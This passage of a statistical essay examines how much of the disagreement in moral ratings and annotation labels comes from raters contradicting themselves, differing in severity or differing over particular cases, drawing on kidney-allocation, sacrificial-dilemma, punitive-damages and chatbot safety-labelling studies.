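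To find out whether the earlier changes had lasted, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether a change between the first two sittings predicted another between the second and third. The odds of a second change (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 3.1 times as high for people who had already changed their rating of a dilemma as for those who hadn't. For a second crossing, the odds were 4.9 times as high for people who had already crossed. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that people had changed their minds for a reason.

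That conclusion is partly right, but the odds ratios don't establish it. A return to an earlier answer also counts as a change, so one odd answer in the middle produces two changes. If a rater says "should" on 90% of occasions, each time independently, the first two answers will differ 18% of the time. When they differ, the third answer has a 50% chance of differing from the second, compared with 11% when the first two are the same. The odds ratio is about 8, even though the rater's leaning never changes. We should therefore expect high odds ratios from occasion noise, and they would be hard to explain if every change had been a lasting change of mind.

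Even with an odds ratio of 4.9, around two thirds of the people who crossed the midpoint did not cross back a week later, if 14% of ratings crossed the first time and 12% the second time. On these figures, a second crossing followed about 32% of first crossings and occurred in about 9% of the other cases.

Under pure occasion noise, more than 32% of changed answers would change back. If someone's answers vary at random around a fixed view, the first and second answers are statistically interchangeable. When they differ and only two answers are possible, the third is equally likely to match either, so half of all changes should be reversed at the third sitting. This holds however strongly the rater leans to one side. If passing changes reverse half of the time and lasting ones never do, a 32% reversal rate would mean that roughly a third of the changes were lasting.

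This estimate is rough and probably too high. Some people will have moved to the midpoint instead of crossing back, which lowers the expected half. The odds ratios also come from a model that allows for how changeable each person and dilemma was in general, so they don't convert exactly into percentages of all ratings. A more direct method would be to count how many people ended up on their original side, the new side or the midpoint, which is possible because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong have published their data.

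Someone may repeat a changed answer a week later because they remember it, even if they had no reason for the change. A person who changes sides because of a good argument may also change back after hearing a better one.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Nearly half had, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma as a result. These people accounted for 16.7% of the changes between the first two sittings and 18.8% of the crossings. Reasons therefore seem to explain few of the changes. The true share could be even smaller, because these percentages include every change those people made, even on dilemmas they had not reconsidered.

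But the same numbers cast doubt on the self-reports. The 16.2% of people who reported a change of mind made 16.7% of the changes, so they changed their ratings only slightly more often than everyone else. If the reports were accurate, we would expect these people to have made reasoned changes in addition to the ordinary wavering. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misjudge their own thinking.

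Participants also took three tests of reflective thinking, on the assumption that reflective people would be more likely to revise a judgment for a reason. None of the tests predicted whether people changed their ratings, and two weakly predicted crossings, but in opposite directions. This is not much evidence either way. Reflective people may be readier to change their minds, but they may also have thought about such questions before and have less to revise.

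An experiment could show why people contradict their own moral labels. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against some of their judgments between sittings, and recent studies with chatbots do something similar. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested whether any influence from a chatbot lasted. In that study, 124 people judged moral dilemmas at three points in time, and some of them discussed twenty dilemmas with a language model that had been given a moral outlook.

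Another study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), used eight stories whose ratings for immorality and for confidence were close to average, so that opinions had room to move either way. People probably also waver on these stories without any persuasion. Researchers can subtract this ordinary wavering from the average change by including a group that has no persuasive conversation, but they still can't tell whether a particular participant who changed their rating would have done so anyway.

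### Unstable answers and shifting decision models

A count of changed answers can also miss a pattern in the changes. When Shvets compared an expert's repeated readings of Sumerian myths, the kappa between the expert's own labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. But in two of the three myths, the expert tended to use much the same sequence of labels each time, starting each one a step earlier or later. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, and the expert had also invented the labels. Still, moral verdicts could change similarly. Anna might rank a set of acts in the same order every time but draw the line for "wrong" in a different place.

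To look beyond the repeated pairs, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate decision model to each person's sixty choices in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict that person's choices on 10,000 new random pairs. Model stability is their term for the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance much as kappa is.

In principle, this is different from response stability. Ben might always weigh the features in the same way and still waver on close calls. Or he might start to care less about waiting time and more about dependents, but keep giving the same answers to the repeated pairs because those pairs are easy for him. Keswani and colleagues split the participants near the middle on both measures, which gave four groups:

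| Answers to repeated pairs | Decision models | People | How their models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features over time, from a higher start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features throughout, with large changes in their weights |

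"Unstable" here means less stable than the median participant, so about half of the participants count as unstable even if everyone is fairly steady.

The two measures are also hard to separate. Their correlation was 0.65, and noisy answers alone could produce much of it. If Ben's weights never change but he wavers on close calls, his sixty choices in each session will contain different random errors, and the models fitted to them will differ too. So the people in the last group may have changed how they decide, or may have had fixed views and given noisy answers.

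Models fitted to a person's choices in different sessions can disagree simply because they have few choices to learn from. Boerstler and colleagues tried to account for this in their earlier study. They invented a fixed rule (prefer the patient who has waited longer, then the one with more elderly dependents, and so on) and applied it without error to the pairs that real participants had seen. In Study Two, models fitted to different sessions of these artificial choices agreed on 88.6% of possible pairs, compared with 79.6% for real people. They take the gap as evidence that people change their decision models between sessions.

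However, the invented rule always gave the same answer when a pair was repeated, which people don't always do. A fairer comparison would add random errors to the rule until it was as inconsistent on the repeated pairs as the participants were. If models of this noisier rule still agreed more often than the models of real people, that would be evidence that how people decide changes. Without that evidence, occasion noise might explain the whole gap.

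They were also surprised that models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same person. But the comparison between people used models fitted to all of a person's sessions, while the comparison within a person used models fitted to only one. Models fitted to less data are less accurate and agree less, so the comparison makes people look less consistent than they are.

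One of the measures in *Moral Change or Noise?* has a similar problem. Keswani and colleagues tracked how the weights changed by adding up the squared changes from one session to the next. This total can't go down, so it would rise over the sessions for everyone, including people whose weights only appeared to change because the estimates were noisy. It rose especially fast in the group that was unstable on both measures, but that could be because those people's weights changed or because their answers were the noisiest.

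Keswani and colleagues trained several AI models to predict participants' choices. For neural networks trained on one person's answers each, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. For GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on all participants' answers together, the difference was 5 points. Any kind of instability would make people harder to predict, so we can't infer its cause from these gaps.

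A better test is whether prediction errors grow over time. A model trained on the first session should predict the second and fifth sessions equally badly if people's answers vary at random around a fixed view, but should do worse on later sessions if their views are drifting. In the group that was unstable on both measures, errors grew over time when the network was trained on session one, three or four. For session two, the trend fell just short of statistical significance. Across all participants, the decision models from two sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

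This is the best evidence in the three studies that some people's way of deciding changed, but it isn't conclusive, because people who grow tired or careless also become harder to predict. A network trained on session four had only session five left to predict, so its errors grew within a single sitting, where tiredness is a natural explanation. The repeated pairs could help tell carelessness from changing views, since each appeared twice per session. If people were just becoming careless, their two answers within a session should match less often in later sessions, whereas if their views were drifting, the two answers should match as often as before but differ more from those in the first session.

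Even clear evidence of drift would not show whether the change was an improvement. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone don't reveal why people changed, and call for data on people's reasons. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have taken a shortcut because they were tired, in which case their earlier answers would be the better guide to what they think. Or they may have worked out over several sessions what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide.

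## How does the calculation change for yes-or-no verdicts?

People in the kidney studies had to pick one of two patients, so like raters who judge acts as wrong or not wrong, they couldn't waver by a point or two as they could on a scale. The calculation with mean squares assumes that occasion noise is equally large for every rater and act. That can't be true of verdicts, because the noise depends on how often a rater would call the act wrong. A rater who would do so 99 times out of 100 varies very little, while one who is evenly torn varies a lot.

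### Close calls and divided populations

Count "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, and let p be the probability that a particular rater calls a particular act wrong on any one occasion. The variance of that rater's verdicts is p(1 − p). It is 0 if the rater always gives the same verdict and reaches its maximum, 0.25, if the rater is evenly torn. For all raters of one act:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

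The first part is the variation within each person, which is the occasion noise for this act. The second is the variation between people, which combines level noise and the stable pattern. If P is the average of p over all raters, the total is P(1 − P).

Suppose Anna calls the bedside lie wrong 90% of the time, Carla 50% and Ben 10%. P is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The within-person part is the average of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, or about 0.143. The three probabilities differ from 0.5 by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the between-person part is 0.32/3, or about 0.107. The two parts add up to 0.25, and 57% of the variance is within people.

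If an act is a close call for everyone, each person's p is near 0.5, so the within-person part is large and the between-person part is small. If half the population firmly condemns the act and the other half firmly accepts it, each person's p is near 0 or 1, so the within-person part is small and the between-person part is large. Both acts would get an even split of verdicts in a single session.

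The within-person share can also be calculated without estimating anyone's p. Two verdicts from the same rater differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and verdicts from two raters picked at random differ with probability 2P(1 − P). So:

within-person share = how often raters contradict themselves / how often they contradict one another

In both invented populations with an alpha of 0, raters contradicted one another 48% of the time. The waverers contradicted themselves just as often, so their within-person share is 100%. The people with settled verdicts never contradicted themselves, so their share is 0%. Two sittings are enough to estimate this share, though the estimate will be rough if few people take part.

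### The disputed kidney pairs

Boerstler and colleagues do not report this split, but readers can calculate it from the published figures for the three disputed pairs in Study Two.

Take the first pair. Participants chose Patient A in 63.2% of their answers, so the total variance is 0.632 × 0.368, or 0.233. The within-person part comes from response stability. A rater's stability s is either p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so s(1 − s) is the same as p(1 − p). Its average over raters is:

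average of s(1 − s) = mean stability × (1 − mean stability) − variance of stability

Mean stability was 85.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points. That gives 0.858 × 0.142 − 0.141² = 0.102, which is 44% of 0.233.

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers choosing Patient A | 63.2% | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Total variance | 0.233 | 0.249 | 0.202 |
| Mean stability (standard deviation) | 85.8% (14.1) | 86.4% (14.4) | 87.9% (14.5) |
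| Within-person part | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| Within-person share | 44% | 39% | 42% |
| Share corrected for 20 or 10 repeats | 46% or 49% | 41% or 43% | 44% or 47% |

The last row corrects for the limited number of answers, which inflates measured stability. If someone who is equally likely to give either verdict answers only twice, the estimate of p(1 − p) averages 0.125 instead of 0.25. Multiplying the estimate by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers, corrects for this. Participants in the analysis saw each repeated pair between about ten and twenty times. The 5,544 answers to repeated pairs average about 18 per person per pair, so the correct figures are probably near the lower ones in the row.

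A little over half of the variance on these pairs came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from people contradicting themselves. The between-person share equals the correlation between a rater's two answers. Before the correction, it was 0.56, 0.61 and 0.58 for the three pairs, within the range of 0.55 to 0.74 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for single sacrificial dilemmas.

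Some people wavered much more than others. Boerstler and colleagues counted between 15 and 23 perfectly stable people on each pair, although their counts add up to 55 people instead of 52. If everyone sits at the middle of their reported band, the people below 80% stability, who were a fifth to a quarter of the group, produced about 60% of the within-person variance. The group's 44% share therefore describes hardly any individual.

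The figures are rough. With about fifty people, sampling error is around plus or minus ten percentage points, so the differences between the three pairs are not meaningful. The choice shares pool all the answers, so people who attended more sessions count more, whereas the stability figures count each person equally. If each person also counted equally in the choice shares, the within-person share for the first pair would be 42% if 58% had chosen Patient A, or 47% if 68% had. Any effect of the shuffled layout and any lasting change of mind during the two weeks count as wavering, while remembering earlier answers makes people look steadier.

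For the three easy pairs, the same arithmetic gives impossible within-person shares of 107%, 124% and 113% because it mixes pooled and averaged figures. The total variances are below 0.01, so tiny discrepancies change the percentages a lot. The true shares are probably still high. Almost everyone usually chose the same patient, so the few contrary answers must have come mostly from people departing from their own usual choice. A high within-person share on an easy item is not a concern when the total variance is this small.

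For the one pair in Study One that divided the participants, the within-person share was 29%, or about 32% after the correction, but both figures come from just 19 people.

### A hidden scale behind the verdicts

Separating level noise from the stable pattern takes verdicts on several acts, not just one, and percentages are awkward to compare between acts. Suppose Ben calls one act wrong 50% of the time and Anna, who is more severe, calls it wrong 88% of the time. On a clearer case, Ben says "wrong" 95% of the time and Anna 99%. The gap has shrunk from 38 points to 4, but the difference in their severity may be the same, because Anna can't go above 100%. In an analysis of percentages, the smaller gap would count as a special reaction to the second act.

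A mixed logistic model avoids this by adding up the terms on a hidden scale that has no ends:

log(chance of "wrong" / chance of "not wrong") = grand mean + item + rater + item-by-rater

A position of 0 on this scale means a 50% chance of saying "wrong", 2 means 88%, 3 means 95% and 5 means 99%. Anna is two points above Ben on both acts, so a rater term alone explains the difference. The Bradley-Terry model of the kidney choices has the same form, with the difference between two patients' scores as the position.

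The program for mixed models in R has a version for verdicts:

```
glmer(label ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | rater) + (1 | item:rater),
      family = binomial, data = ratings)
```

The model includes occasion noise, although the formula has no visible term for it. At each sitting, chance moves the rater up or down from their usual position, and they say "wrong" if they end up above zero. The model assumes that these movements follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve and has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

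That number is a convention. A verdict shows only which side of zero a rater ended up on, so doubling every position and every chance movement would leave all the verdicts the same. The data therefore can't determine the unit of the scale. The model sets the unit by fixing the occasion noise at 3.29 and measures everything else against it. If a second group of raters has the same differences of opinion but wavers less, its occasion noise will still be 3.29, and its estimated variances for items, raters and interactions will be larger even though the group doesn't disagree more. For the same reason, the kidney raters who answered haphazardly got small weights for every feature.

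With one verdict per rater and act, the model can't separate the stable pattern from occasion noise, just as it can't with ratings. It then fixes their combined variance at 3.29, which shrinks the estimates for items and raters.

The between-person share of variance also differs between the hidden scale and the verdicts. Suppose raters' positions on one act follow a bell curve with a variance of 3.29, so that half of the variance on the hidden scale is between people. If the average position is 0, the between-person share for the verdicts is only 36%. If the average position is 3, so that about 88% of verdicts are "wrong", the share falls to 26%. The raters differ by the same amount on the hidden scale in both cases, but when most verdicts are already "wrong", those differences rarely change a verdict.

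For the first kidney pair, differences between people account for 56% of the variance in the choices, which corresponds to about 75% on the hidden scale if people's positions follow a bell curve. One researcher could therefore report that 44% of the variance was occasion noise and another that about 25% was, from the same answers. Both would be right, but they would have to say which scale they used. The figure for the choices is more useful for predicting how many labels would change if people judged the items again, while the hidden-scale figure is better for comparing differences between raters across clear and borderline acts.

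### One true answer per item

Researchers who work with labelled data often use a different model, meant to separate good labels from mistakes without any repeats. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed it for patient records, which are error-prone and where nobody knows the true answer. Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), including Skene, asked ten anaesthetists to judge from records whether 200 patients were fit for an operation, in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*. They estimated each patient's "true" fitness by maximum likelihood and compared each anaesthetist with the consensus, finding that they ranged from optimists to pessimists.

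The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has a set of error rates, such as the chance of saying "not wrong" when the truth is "wrong". The method starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority verdicts, and then repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes both steps. The first estimates how likely each possible true label is, given everyone's verdicts and error rates. The second re-estimates the error rates by comparing each rater's verdicts with those estimates.

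The method can overrule a majority. Suppose Anna and Ben are each right 60% of the time and Carla is right 90% of the time. If Anna and Ben say "wrong" and Carla says "not wrong", the odds that the act is wrong are (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9), or 1 to 4, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand, so the method adopts Carla's verdict. Overruling the majority is sensible when one rater is better at finding a fact, such as a patient's fitness.

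For contested moral questions, the results depend mostly on the assumption that there is one true label. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) explains that models of this family treat disagreement as noise around a hidden true label, and therefore as evidence that raters are unreliable. Someone with a minority view will often contradict the estimated true label, so the model will estimate a high error rate for that person. Asking the same rater again raises the estimate further. If Ben calls the same lie acceptable in January and in June, the model counts two errors, although a variance split would treat his consistent answers as a settled opinion.

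If there are moral truths, a minority view may be an error, but the model includes no independent measure of those truths. It estimates them from which raters agree with each other, so if most raters shared a prejudice, the few who rejected it would get high error rates.

The model can also make a contested item look nearly certain. Suppose twenty raters, each assumed to be right 80% of the time, split 12 to 8. Opposing verdicts cancel out in pairs, leaving four on the majority side. Each of these multiplies the odds in the majority's favour by 4, so the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1. A 60/40 split therefore gives a probability above 99%, because the model treats the eight dissenting verdicts as independent mistakes.

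Something similar happened with real labels. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) applied the method to two datasets in which many raters had judged content as safe or unsafe. The method gave more than 99% confidence to 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised unsafe items 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli thinks the model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The second dataset was nearly a crossed design, so missing labels are unlikely to explain the result.

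Kohli also found that plain vote shares from a sample of raters were much closer to the full group's vote shares than the model's estimates were. This isn't surprising, since the model isn't designed to reproduce vote shares, and Kohli concedes that the comparison penalises it for working as intended. The analysis also doesn't use repeated verdicts, so it can't show how much of the disagreement was legitimate, and some of the "safe" labels may have been slips.

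A more flexible model, *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), assumes that an item can have a different true label for each group of raters, such as a political or age group. The paper tests the model on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the two groups disagreed on more items, the Dawid-Skene model and four other methods got the minority's labels wrong more often, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of rater reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older model it most resembles.

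But the simulated raters fit NUTMEG's assumptions exactly. Everyone in a group held the same view and departed from it only by answering at random. In a real group, someone with a sincere and lasting view of their own would look careless, because NUTMEG still assumes a single truth within each group. That is better than assuming one for the whole population if the groups are well chosen, but the researcher has to know which groups matter, and moral disagreements don't always follow age or party.

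### Each rater's settled answer

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021) uses repeated labels to avoid assuming that each item has one true answer. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how well a classifier would do if every rater judged it by their own opinion. They define a rater's primary label as the answer that rater would give most often if they judged an item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers. They aim to estimate how these primary labels are distributed.

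The first step is to find the flip rate, the chance that a label differs from the rater's primary label. Two answers from the same rater contradict each other if exactly one of them is flipped:

self-contradiction rate = 2 × flip rate × (1 − flip rate)

Solving for the flip rate gives:

flip rate = (1 − √(1 − 2 × self-contradiction rate)) / 2

Few datasets contain many items that the same person labeled more than once, so Gordon and colleagues pool items with similar vote shares. In a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic". That implies a flip rate of about 17.6%.

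The next step removes the expected flips from the vote share. For two possible answers:

settled share = (observed share − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate)

If six of ten labels are "toxic", the settled share is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or 65%, and the share for "not toxic" is 35%. (Gordon and colleagues give 54% and 28% for this example and set aside the remaining 18% as labels that aren't primary, but this doesn't follow from their formula.) A negative result becomes zero. The last step is to draw about ten labels per item from the adjusted shares and score the classifier against them.

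This method distinguishes the two invented populations, which the agreement coefficients cannot do. In the population where everyone wavers and says "wrong" 60% of the time, the self-contradiction rate is 48%, the flip rate is 40% and the settled share is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8), or 100%, which is correct because everyone leans towards "wrong". In the population with firm verdicts, the flip rate is 0 and the settled share stays at 60%.

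The reported effects on classifiers are large. Gordon and colleagues used the toxic comments to score a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority answer. Their measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. This classifier scores 1 against majority labels by definition, but it scored 0.697 against the individual labels and 0.734 against the estimated settled answers. It caught only 49% of the settled "toxic" labels. A real classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

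So removing the estimated flips restored only about an eighth of what the perfect classifier lost when it was scored against individual labels instead of the majority's. If the method is right, most of the disagreement about these comments was between raters who would give the same labels again. For adult content on web pages, the correction raised accuracy even less, from 79.1% to 79.5%.

The largest correction, from 49.1% to 62.6%, was for the credibility of news articles. It is also the least trustworthy, because that dataset had no repeated labels. Gordon and colleagues instead estimated the flip rate from how well a recommender algorithm could predict each rater's labels from those of similar raters. They admit that such an algorithm is poor at predicting people whose stable views don't match any group's. It therefore tends to count those views as flips. For the adult content, where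 both methods were possible, the algorithm gave an average flip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from the repeated labels.

Gordon and colleagues also tested the procedure on 2,662 cases where a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the most frequent answer as the primary label. The estimated flip rate was 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%. When they used only one label from each rater, the deconvolution brought accuracy 27% closer to the value based on the primary labels, and ROC AUC 36% closer. These improvements still leave most of the gap, and three answers are few for determining a rater's usual view.

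The method's weakest assumption is that everyone judging a similar item has the same flip rate. If half the raters always give the same answer and the other half give each answer almost equally often, the average flip rate is close to 25%. The self-contradiction rate is also about 25%, which the formula converts to a flip rate of only 15%. The kidney data show a smaller underestimate. For the first disputed pair, participants contradicted themselves about 20% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 11.5%, but the average participant departed from their usual choice 14.2% of the time.

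The error is worse if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 60% of raters lean towards condemning an act but say "wrong" only 70% of the time, while the other 40% firmly accept it. Then 42% of all verdicts are "wrong", the formula gives a flip rate of about 15%, and the estimated settled share condemning the act is 39%. The true figure is 60%, so the correction moves the estimate further from the truth and still shows a majority accepting the act. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that unequal flip rates can defeat the method, but they think it unlikely because many raters would have to flip on the same item by chance. However, such flips would not depend on chance if reluctant critics of an act are generally less sure than its defenders. Repeating the item often enough to estimate each rater's leaning would solve this, but it would require many more verdicts.

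The method also treats a slight leaning as a settled answer. A rater who says "wrong" 51% of the time gets the same primary label as one who always says it, but the variance split counts the first rater as a source of occasion noise. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that such a rater might be content with either verdict.

Later research has often kept the individual labels without using repeated labels to remove noise. Ivey and colleagues cite models trained on every combination of rater and item, including one by Gordon and others (2022), and object that these models learn from mistakes as well as opinions. They suggest removing the noise with NUTMEG first. Repeated labels would also make it possible to remove noise, without assigning people to groups, but only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, report how consistently raters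 agree with themselves, according to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026). One person interviewed for that study called measuring this "low-hanging fruit", but very few of the interviewees had done it.

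## How much do raters differ in severity, and how much over particular cases?

Even raters who never contradict themselves can differ in severity (level noise) or over particular items (the stable pattern). Researchers can subtract a rater's severity from the labels, but not the stable pattern, which changes how the rater ranks the acts.

Suppose four people rate three acts from 1 to 7:

| | Bedside lie | Broken promise | Shoplifting | Average |
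|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| David | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Anna rates every act three points more harshly than Ben does. Centring, which means subtracting each rater's own average, turns both their rows into −1, 0, 1, so they no longer disagree. Carla and David are equally severe on average, so centring leaves them as far apart as before, with −1, 0, 1 for Carla and 1, 0, −1 for David. Carla thinks shoplifting is the worst of the three acts, and David thinks the lie is. Averaging Anna's and Ben's labels keeps the order they agree on, but averaging Carla's and David's gives every act a 4, which matches neither view.

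Centring also discards information about whether a rater considers an act wrong. If any rating above 4 means "wrong", Anna condemns all three acts and Ben condemns none, but their centred ratings are identical. Centring requires raters to judge comparable acts. If Anna had rated only murders, her high average would reflect the acts she rated, and subtracting it would make a murder look like an ordinary act. When raters judge all the items in one sitting, centring removes the overall effect of their mood that day along with their lasting severity.

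### Outrage, punishment and dollars

In some American lawsuits, a jury can order a company to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish it and are added to the victim's compensation. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein studied how people arrive at such awards in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), and described the same experiment for lawyers in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. Each person read ten short cases in which an injured customer had sued a company. The cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and sometimes the harm to the customer.

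One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the company should be punished, both from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount in dollars. The researchers calculated how much of the variance in the answers came from the cases, then repeated the calculation after replacing each person's answers with their ranks. They also simulated juries by drawing twelve answers to a case at random and taking the median.

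| Question | Variance due to the case | The same, using ranks | Correlation between two sets of simulated juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 29% | 42% | 0.87 |
| Punishment | 49% | 58% | 0.89 |
| Dollars | 6% | 51% | 0.42 |

The other 71% of the variance in outrage came from severity and pattern noise. Each person judged each case only once, so the pattern noise includes occasion noise.

The two columns of percentages give a rough idea of how the 71% divides between severity and pattern noise. Ranking gives everyone the same average, so it removes severity. If ranking changed nothing else, severity made up about 31% of the original variance in outrage, because 29/(100 − 31) is 42%, and pattern noise made up the other 40%. For punishment, the same calculation gives 16% for severity and 35% for pattern noise. But ranking also removes differences in how widely people spread their ratings,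 which makes the severity figures too high, and it discards the size of the gaps between cases, which could make them too high or too low.

By these estimates, people differed more over particular cases than in severity, as the judges in the sentencing study apparently did. But occasion noise could reverse the order. Suppose about a third of the variance between raters was unstable, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for sacrificial dilemmas. For outrage, a third of 71% is about 24%. If all of that belongs to pattern noise, the stable pattern shrinks from 40% to 16%, about half the size of severity. For punishment, the stable pattern would be about 18%, roughly equal to severity. People may well be steadier about negligent companies than about sacrificial dilemmas, so these figures only show how much the lack of a second sitting matters.

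Sunstein and colleagues conclude that people's moral judgments are remarkably widely shared, at least about cases like these. Their conclusion is about groups, so it is compatible with the finding that cases explain only 29% of the variance in individual jurors' outrage. Averaging twelve jurors' answers would divide the noise variance by twelve, so the expected correlation between two sets of juries is about 0.29/(0.29 + 0.71/12), or 0.83, for outrage, 0.92 for punishment and 0.43 for dollars. All three are close to the simulated results, although the simulation used medians rather than averages.

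Demographic groups agreed even more closely. Men's and women's average punishment ratings correlated at 0.974 across the 28 versions, and most correlations between ethnic, income and age groups were about 0.99. But on average, women rated the companies' behaviour 0.52 points more outrageous than men did, and their punishment ratings were 0.37 points higher. Men and women therefore differed mainly in severity. They also differed slightly over particular cases, because women were especially severe when the victim was a woman.

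These results may not apply to more divisive topics. Sunstein and colleagues, whose study Exxon funded, expect that groups could differ more over civil rights or the environment. The average jury punishments also ranged widely across cases, from about 0.5 to 5.1, which raises the share of the variance due to cases.

The order of the cases may also have added to the apparent pattern noise. Everyone judged one case on its own before seeing the others. With nothing to compare it with, people rated a serious case as less serious and a mild case as more serious. If researchers combine first and later ratings, two people's ratings of a case can differ just because it came first for one of them.

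### Why dollars exaggerate severity

The case explained only 6% of the variance in dollar awards, but 51% after the awards were converted to ranks. People therefore ordered the cases about as consistently with dollars as with ratings, but they disagreed about how much money a given amount of wrongdoing deserves.

A scale from 0 to 6 has the same ends for everyone, each described in words. A dollar scale starts at zero but has no upper limit. In experiments on loudness, where people can also use any number they like, researchers often tell everyone to give one particular sound the same number, such as 5. Psychologists call this reference value a modulus. Without one, each person picks their own reference value but tends to keep the ratios between sounds the same.

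Sunstein and colleagues give an example in which one observer's ratings are twenty times another's. In thousands of dollars, Ben might award 10 and 25 in two cases, and Anna 200 and 500. They agree that the second case deserves two and a half times as much as the first. But if we divide the variance of these four awards in the usual way, 71% comes from severity, 16% from the case and 13% from pattern noise. This pattern noise is only apparent, because Ben and Anna differ by the same factor in both cases. A judge who lengthens every sentence by a fixed proportion would also seem to add pattern noise.

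Taking logarithms turns Anna's factor of twenty into a constant difference. The pattern noise then disappears, and centring removes the rest of the disagreement. In the real data, logarithms raised the share of variance due to the case from 6% to 42%. Anna's kind of severity can't explain the whole increase, because logarithms also reduce the influence of a few enormous awards. In the version that people punished most severely, the median simulated jury awarded $2 million, but the 95% range ran from $500,000 to $15 million.

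Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein found no significant correlation between people's average awards and several likely predictors, including how important they considered malice or the victim's harm. This suggests that the differences were largely arbitrary, but a missing correlation is weak evidence, and someone who awards twenty times as much as another person might really want companies to suffer more. An experiment by Michael Saks and others, cited by Sunstein and colleagues, gives some support to the modulus explanation. People's awards for pain and suffering varied much less when they were told the average award for similar injuries or given examples.

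The simulated juries also suggest that dollars obscured people's agreement. Juries that rated punishment from 0 to 6 predicted the typical dollar award in each case better than juries that chose dollar amounts (correlations of 0.77 and 0.69). A dataset that records moral severity in dollars or years of prison will therefore tend to show more level noise than one with a bounded scale, even if the raters hold the same views.

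### Safety labels for chatbot conversations

Raters who test chatbots judge whether a conversation is safe. This isn't quite a moral judgment, but moral views can affect it. *DICES Dataset* (2023) includes a set of 350 conversations, each labelled by 123 people, or 104 after excluding raters whose work raised quality concerns. The remaining 36,400 sets of ratings work out to one per rater per conversation, so any difference over a particular conversation that severity doesn't explain could be either a rater's lasting reaction to it or occasion noise.

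Safety experts labelled the same conversations. They rated 30% of them unsafe when the crowd rated them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. If the two groups had ranked the conversations identically and differed only in where they drew the line, all the disagreements would have gone in one direction. The experts' stricter standard probably explains most of the 30%, but it can't explain the 4%, which could reflect a different view of particular content or slips by an expert.

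*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applies multilevel (mixed) models to 1,340 conversations with 60 to 104 raters each. It reports strong effects of combinations of rater characteristics, such as race or ethnicity with gender, and education among Indigenous raters. Such an effect is a difference in severity if the group is generally more or less ready than others to call conversations unsafe, and centring each rater's labels would then erase it.

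The paper also found that the effect of race depended on how severe the content was. The gap between groups therefore changes from one conversation to the next, so this is a difference in pattern that centring would not remove. It could come from different moral views or from one group using more of the scale than another. Passing moods are an unlikely explanation, since they should mostly cancel out across many raters. A group effect therefore contains less occasion noise than one rater's reaction to one conversation, but it doesn't show how much individuals within the group differ.

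### Repeating a verdict within minutes

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), people in the control group usually gave the same moral verdict when asked twice. Each of the study's 2,159 participants judged two of 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are at fault in a personal conflict. The control group did an unrelated task on each dilemma's topic before answering again, and 5.3% of their answers changed sides or became less confident.

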